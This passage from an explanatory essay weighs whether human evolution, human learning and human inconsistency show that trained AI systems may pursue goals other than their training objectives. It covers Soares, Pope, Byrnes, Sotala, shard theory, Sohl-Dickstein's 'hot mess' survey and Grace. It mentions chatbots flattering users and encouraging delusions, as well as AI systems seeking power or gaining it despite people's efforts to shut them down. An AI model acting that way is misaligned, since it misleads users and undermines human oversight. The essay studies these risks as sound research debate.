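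Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed if something made from your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible, and whether you would object if your children could live on happily without any genes. Someone whose final goal was fitness would answer yes to both. Most people would surely refuse the first offer, and many would not mind the second change much.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a post written in response to the book, argues that Soares's side misunderstands what a gene is. For the purposes of selection, a gene is a unit of heredity, whatever molecule carries it. If genes were the DNA molecules themselves, organisms should fill their cells with spare copies, which would take few resources, but they generally do not. So parents who want children with some of their own traits already want to pass on genes in the relevant sense. According to the post,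 most people also want a future with many people similar to themselves.

This weakens Soares's question about children without genes, but there are other tests of whether people want fitness. Parents can love an adopted child who inherited none of their genes. Byrnes points out that people who explicitly wanted fitness would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. A commenter on the 2026 post concluded that people reproduce much more than they would by chance and much less than they could, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

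### Whether selection had one target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) disputes the claim that evolution optimized for fitness. In England, light-colored peppered moths were hard for birds to see until factories blackened the surroundings. Selection then favored dark moths, and when the air became cleaner it favored light ones again. A biologist can say that selection favored fitness throughout, but the color it favored changed twice.

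Sotala also gives the example of a breeder who has 100 moths and prefers light ones. At the start, 60 percent of the copies of a color gene are the light version. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies reproduce, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. The light version's share rises to 67.5 percent in the next generation. On Sotala's assumptions about how many offspring the moths have, the light version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favored lightness. They do not mean that the breeder was aiming for fitness, and a breeder who preferred dark moths would have made the dark version fitter.

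On this view, people still pursue what selection favored, including sex, having children and looking after them. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Children are a burden to foragers but an asset to farmers, who have larger families. Sotala infers that evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other desires, and that it still works much as it always did. Developers can keep an AI system's objective constant, so the system should be more likely to do what they trained it to do.

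The comparison with foragers explains only part of the fall in births. Child mortality among foragers is so high that women need more than four births each just to maintain the population. An average of one child per woman in a country where nearly every child survives is therefore not a return to the forager pattern.

The argument about AI also does not depend on there being a single target. People who use saccharin still have the liking for sweetness that selection favored, but saccharin satisfies it without providing nutrition. Developers care about the effects of an AI system's goals, so they could be disappointed even if the system kept every goal that its training had favored. Old goals can also lead to new behavior when new options appear. People feared disease for thousands of years before that fear could lead anyone to plan the eradication of smallpox. Other people welcomed the eradication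 because they shared the fear, but developers might not share an AI system's goals.

### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Other critics think natural selection is the wrong process to compare with AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) notes that in other species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes reach later generations. Humans began to pass on part of their learning through culture, so knowledge could accumulate. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and he expects no similar jump in AI. *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* describes his view as being that training is more like one continuous lifetime.

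Pope and Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, have both argued that learning in a human brain is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is.

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide how a brain develops | Connections in the brain | Weights in the network |
| What guides the changes | Who leaves more descendants | Rewards, such as food and praise, and failed predictions | The score that developers chose |
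| How soon it can correct a mistake | Over generations | Within seconds or years | At any point in training |

Genes change too slowly for selection to have countered effective contraception when people started using it. But AI developers can stop training, test the network, change the objective and continue. Pope argued that developers would repeat the human case only if they deliberately built a learner whose objective left out human values, let it do vastly more optimizing than the process that produced it, and then failed to supervise it.

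A genome also cannot specify a brain in detail, since the human genome has about 3 billion letters and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that there may be no genome that reliably makes adults want something as abstract as fitness, whatever their upbringing. Selection's failure to find one would then be very weak evidence about gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections directly.

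*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) compares AI training to dog breeding, because developers, like breeders, choose both the environment and what to reward. After some ten thousand years with humans, dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The post does not treat this as proof of safety, because superintelligent dogs might get rid of humans and fill the world with ideal owners who were kinder and more playful.

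The same post weakens the squirrel argument by pointing out that a genome cannot represent the idea of inclusive fitness, but a trained language model can define it well and describe what people want. The model's goals could therefore form after it has the concepts to state better ones. However, a system can understand a goal without having it. Some chatbots, for example, have encouraged users' delusions even though they can recognize an irrational belief.

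Yudkowsky and Soares interpret this behavior as an urge to flatter, comparable to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. The post on selective breeding attributes it to the objective, since training had rewarded chatbots for pleasing users. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for making the base objective match what developers want, and "inner alignment" for making the mesa-objective match the base objective. If developers rewarded flattery and got flattery, the failure was one of outer alignment. The comparison with evolution is about inner alignment, so this case supports it only if chatbots flatter people in ways that their training did not reward.

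The comparison with human learning is also less reassuring than it may seem. The brain's reward system helps shape what people want, but people don't always want whatever would activate it most. Byrnes, for example, says he does not want to take cocaine. Through years of rewarding experiences, someone can come to value a friend or a piece of work for its own sake, and then turn down a drug that would be more rewarding. This is a second human example of a learner's goals differing from the signal that shaped them. Many of the goals people learn this way are good, but some children enjoy bullying others, and parents can't choose which experiences a child's brain finds rewarding. Developers have more control than parents over what they reward.

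Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the companion website that developers still do not know which internal structures produce the behavior they reward. Both writers expect any method of growing an AI system, including methods with no parallel in biology, to produce complications of some kind. This may be right, but the claim is about how little developers understand, and human evolution adds little evidence for it.

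### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions, though he accepts it as an existence proof. He instead imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them brains that learn, along with innate drives such as hunger, an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested them in the Africa of the time, adjusted the design until it worked, and then left.

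When Ev comes back in 2025, people still have the drives she gave them, but they live in ways she could not have foreseen. They eat ice cream, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Byrnes argues that Ev would be surprised, and that developers who design an AI system's drives might be surprised too. He does not claim that she would be disappointed. Because she is fictional, anyone can decide whether she cared about DNA in particular or would be happy with some other way of passing on traits.

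Ev's creations surprised her mainly because they kept changing their own circumstances. People come up with ideas, reject the bad ones and build on the rest. Each round gives them new options, so they face situations in which their drives are untested. Byrnes expects future AI systems to do this in every field. In January 2025 he thought that public systems could not yet do it to any significant degree, and he noted that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI has since proved several. But he was more concerned about fields such as law and philosophy, where no computer program can check an answer as it can check a proof.

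The strongest reason to expect a better outcome is that developers can stay involved with an AI system rather than leave it alone for 100,000 years. Pope and Beren Millidge, another critic of the sharp left turn, argue that people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. For example, nearly everyone opposes making a super-plague, even though almost nobody knows how to make one. An AI system that had learned such preferences could apply them to abilities it gained later, and it could ask people when it was unsure.

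Byrnes grants that supervision makes a large difference, but he remains mostly pessimistic. An AI system running a company would have to keep solving problems that nobody had thought of when it was tested. If people reviewed each of its new ideas, they could correct its goals as they went along, but they would also slow it down. Developers who let it work alone for long periods would be in a position more like Ev's. The disagreement is therefore partly about how people will use AI systems, and evidence from human evolution can't settle that question.

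### How much one case can prove

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces a creature that wants it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this but rejects any stronger conclusion. Sotala's objection changes how we should describe the base objective, and Cannell's concerns how well humans have achieved it, but neither gives us reason to think that most people have fitness as a final goal.

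One example is very weak evidence of how often the objectives differ. Suppose AI systems with goals came from the same pool as humans, and that before looking at humans we thought every frequency of mismatch, from 0 to 100 percent, was equally likely. After we observe one mismatch, Bayes' theorem gives a frequency *f* a probability density of 2*f*. The average estimate is then two-thirds, but there is a 90 percent chance that the true frequency lies between about 22 and 97 percent. Even this range is too favorable to the analogy, because AI systems do not come from the same pool. Gradient descent adjusts the network directly, and developers can change the objective during training.

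It is just as hard to say how far the goals of AI systems would depart from their training objectives. Humans have departed far from maximizing fitness if we count the children they could have had, but not if we count how many people are alive. There is also no common scale for comparing a missed chance to have a third child with an AI system's disregard for human life. Someone could accept every claim about human evolution and still expect AI systems to depart from their training objectives only in harmless ways.

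Researchers can answer some of these questions directly by experimenting on AI systems. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution to estimating one war's casualties from the average for all wars, when reports from that war are available. Evolution produced humans once, but developers can train a thousand systems on the maze task and count how many pursue red objects instead of doors. They can also make one in a hundred training doors blue and see how much the number falls. They can't as easily test a system in circumstances it will create for itself years later.

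## What AI risk arguments take from human behavior

Writers on AI risk use humans as evidence for two different points, sometimes on the same page. They cite contraception to show that people are adaptation executors, whose goals are not what selection favored. They also cite science and engineering as evidence that people are planners who get past one obstacle after another to reach a distant result.

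### Many desires and one ability to reason

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about their inclusive fitness. They would eat because they knew they needed food to reproduce, and they would give up candy as soon as it reduced their fitness. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they became too sick to help more than they burdened the family, and would then kill themselves. Yudkowsky thinks such creatures are possible in principle, so he has to explain why selection produced humans instead.

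Yudkowsky's explanation depends on the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences, so selection gave them a taste for fat, as it gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts. When human ancestors began to reason about all kinds of subjects, they used this ability to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing those rewards with a single desire for fitness would have meant rebuilding the brain, and selection can't redesign a whole system at once. "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire," Yudkowsky writes. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. The shards include desires for sugar, sex, status, music and learning for its own sake.

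Yudkowsky's adaptation executor can therefore plan, but its plans may be as simple as working out how to get more apples off a tree. The essay explains why people reason about how to get what they want, but not why someone would work toward one result for fifteen years. An AI system that set out to take over the world for the sake of some goal would have to do something closer to that long-term work.

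### Tenacity

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces human persistence to natural selection. Prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or a popular friend left more descendants than people who lazed around looking at the water. Selection therefore favored wanting things and going after them, even though people wanted meals and axes rather than descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some people give up at the first difficulty, but they credit humanity's big achievements in science and engineering to "tenacious individuals and institutions". They doubt that any mind could match those achievements without some tenacity. They also cite birth control as a case where clever creatures stopped doing what selection had favored.

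Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to mean a pattern of behavior, not a feeling. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI system wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. *The Road to Wanting* argues that this ability comes in degrees. A thermostat keeps a room warm but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and leave it outside while she checked the burrow. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he repeated this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think each small gain in flexibility helped animals survive, so selection kept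 producing creatures that act as though they want things.

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares claims that an AI system that can finish long, difficult projects will act as though it wants things, because it has to keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles. He adds that it may not want what its developers trained it to pursue, just as early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, not fitness.

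Some arguments for AI risk rely much less on how humans plan. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at certain tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. He expects strong incentives to build them. If he is right, developers will try to build planners whether or not humans evolved to be planners. Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence likewise starts from what would be useful to an agent with a given goal, rather than from human behavior.

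### Whether the two pictures fit together

People can be adaptation executors and still be evidence that capable minds pursue distant goals. The two claims would conflict if executors acted on whatever impulse the situation triggered, because such people would not finish medical school. But the argument from evolution requires only that people do not aim at fitness, and it would still work if culture, rather than evolved mechanisms, supplied most of their goals. How consistently people pursue those goals is a separate question, as these invented cases show.

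| | Keeps to the goal for years | Soon gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wants as many descendants as possible | A man who spends twenty years donating sperm at every clinic that will take him | A man who resolves to do this and never makes an appointment |
| Wants something else | A surgeon with one child who trained for fifteen years | A man who wants to be a surgeon and never applies to medical school |

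The misalignment argument is about AI systems that resemble the surgeon. She executes adaptations, in that selection favored fitness but she wants something else, and she plans effectively to get what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction with Deep Blue, which IBM built to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched for good chess moves, not for ways to bring its engineers the fame and promotion they wanted.

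The argument is therefore consistent, but its evidence on low birth rates describes whole populations, while its evidence on great scientific projects describes unusually persistent people. If one person in a hundred would stay with a scientific problem for ten years, a country of 50 million would have 500,000 such people, enough to fill its laboratories even if everyone else dropped most projects within a month. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because they claim only that a mind able to match humanity's output would need some tenacity.

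Institutions are harder to draw inferences from. A research program can continue for a century even if nobody works on it for more than ten years. A commenter on Soares's post argued that a system can achieve long-run goals without its main components wanting to, and thought this was common in corporations. The staff may want only their salaries and a good result this quarter. An institution's success then shows that something kept the project on course, but not that any one person wanted the final result.

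Individuals can also pursue a goal skillfully without making it their own. Another commenter objected to Soares that they could pursue any goal for any length of time without devoting their whole life to it. A lawyer may work for six years to win a client's case and then argue the opposite position for someone else. She presumably has further goals that the case serves, such as earning her fee and building her reputation. But she would not fight to keep the case going if her client decided to drop it, so her persistence is not evidence of a goal that she would defend against other people.

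A third commenter observed that many human wants come and go without people trying to preserve them. They compared these wants to an apple-pie business, which forms when pies are profitable and closes when they are not. The reply was that such a business serves more lasting goals, such as money, status and providing for a family. The stability of students' broad life goals into midlife fits both views, since people can pursue one lasting goal through a series of projects.

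### Values that depend on the situation

Pope and Turner developed shard theory, which explains human values as many separate learned influences, which they call shards, that different situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person is more inclined to seek out friends and amuse them in similar situations.

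Yudkowsky's shards are tastes that natural selection matched to things that once aided reproduction. Pope and Turner think that genes supply only crude rewards, and that people build their values from these through experience. A defender of their view can point to blind people, who miss every reward that comes from seeing a smile but do not seem to care less about others. This would be surprising if people's values depended on exactly the right set of innate rewards.

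In shard theory, too, people do not aim at fitness, but the theory leaves open how consistent they are. A medical student's wish for her friends' company may become active when they call and lead her to go out the night before an exam, but the same wish could also lead her to spend months planning a reunion. The important question for the argument about AI is whether some influence stays active in enough different situations to guide a plan for years. A student who rebuilds her study routine after every move, with no timetable forcing her to, is evidence that this can happen in people.

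### The "hot mess" survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, challenged the planner picture more directly. He argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence usually assume that a more intelligent system will also be more coherent, pursuing one well-defined goal more consistently than any human does. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. He proposed that greater intelligence tends to make an agent less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

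To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one who had made a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the entities before sending them out. Within each category, the more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

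The survey measured the opinions of eleven people with similar training, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. He suggested that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its reasons. A commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum discussion of the survey, made a similar point about an oak tree. An oak next to a lever that dispensed water would never pull the lever, even when the tree was dry, but raters may still call the tree coherent because its behavior is simple to describe.

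The same discussion raised a problem with the list of institutions. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated, so that out of 100 institutions, 25 have both, 25 have only intelligence, 25 have only coherence and 25 have neither. If institutions with neither rarely become well known, a list of familiar names will leave them out. All the less intelligent institutions on the list will then be coherent, compared with half of the more intelligent ones. The list would show the pattern Sohl-Dickstein found even though the two qualities are unrelated.

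"Coherence" also has several meanings. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a follow-up on AI models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured what share of the models' error came from inconsistency between attempts rather than from systematic mistakes. The relation between this share and model size varied between experiments. Replying to a critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured.

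Commenters on the critique pointed out that the 2023 survey had also combined different questions by asking raters both how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A woman who cares about surgery, her children and sailing is hard to describe with one simple goal, but she may still plan well, arranging her life so that the three rarely conflict. A man who gives up smoking every January and starts again every February, without ever trying a different method, is failing as a planner because he keeps undermining himself.

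Sohl-Dickstein hoped that later studies would replace opinions with measurements. For living things, he suggested estimating the share of time or food that goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, and treating this share as incoherence. Applied to people, this measure would confuse having goals other than fitness with being inconsistent. It would rate a monk who kept his vows for fifty years as highly incoherent, but might not give that rating to a man who drifted between affairs and fathered nine children. Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion for institutions was better because it compared how an institution uses its resources with its own mission.

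### Agents that are only partly goal-directed

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls a system a pseudo-agent if it tends to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. An ideal maximizer with the goal of keeping a room at 68 degrees would do far more than run a heater. It might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. Humans are pseudo-agents too, because no physical system can do all the calculations that perfect maximizing requires.

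Grace writes that humans seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming", so she does not conclude that anything as goal-directed as a human would be safe. She hopes that many useful systems could be less like maximizers than people are. For example, a machine with a huge number of if–then rules might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy it or trying to improve itself. She thinks customers may prefer such machines, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

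The tidying machine resembles Fabre's first wasp, which followed her routine well until someone moved the cricket. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the machine to fail at anything as unpredictable as curing cancer. Grace could answer that many jobs are more like tidying. They disagree partly about which jobs people will give to AI systems, and we can learn little about that from human behavior.

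Other parts of Grace's case apply to agents as goal-directed as humans. She notes that people often have goals for the next few years but rarely for the next hundred, and that someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to gather resources for later. People's values also differ, probably even after long reflection. If an AI system's values were at least as close to yours as another person's are, having the AI control the future might be no worse for you than having that person control it.

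Grace also doubts that human success demonstrates the power of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated shared knowledge and better ways of working together. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Humanity's achievements are therefore weak evidence of what one clever planner could do alone. But Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at using shared knowledge and coordinating, so they might not have to work alone.

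### What inconsistent people have done to the planet

People have covered much of the land with farms, roads and cities without becoming coherent in Sohl-Dickstein's sense. One commenter on his survey argued that roads and helicopters would hardly appear by accident, and that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous even if it is a "hot mess". Another rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of amoebas. In that version, humans keep killing amoebas with bleach while the amoebas reassure themselves that humans are so intelligent that they must be too incoherent to be a threat.

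Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this possibility. He described an agent's effectiveness as roughly

*E* = *A* × *s*,

where *A* is its total ability and *s* is the share of that ability it applies coherently. Suppose a simple creature has an ability of 10 and applies 80 percent of it, so that *E* is 8. A much cleverer one has an ability of 1,000 but applies only 20 percent of it, so its *E* is 200. It is a quarter as coherent and 25 times as effective. It would be less effective than the simple creature only if it applied less than 0.8 percent of its ability. The survey can't tell us whether coherence falls that fast, because the raters only put entities in order and did not say how far apart they were.

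This reply is a strong answer to the idea that inconsistency makes a powerful agent harmless, but it gives less support to the fear that an AI system would work secretly for years toward one goal. Someone who pours bleach into a sink has no long-range plan against amoebas. They want a clean sink, know how to get one, and don't care about the amoebas. An agent needs to be consistent for only a few minutes to do this kind of harm, but it must already be far more powerful than its victims.

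Humans gained their power over thousands of years, mostly through people trying to grow a crop or build a better tool. Amoebas could not notice or stop this, but people could notice an AI system gaining power and might be able to shut it down. To gain power despite their resistance, a system would probably have to plan further ahead than someone cleaning a sink. But it might not need to plan the whole course. The cook who ended up with two restaurants never looked more than two years ahead, and an AI system could also gain a great deal of power through steps that each seemed worthwhile at the time, especially if people kept giving it more to do.
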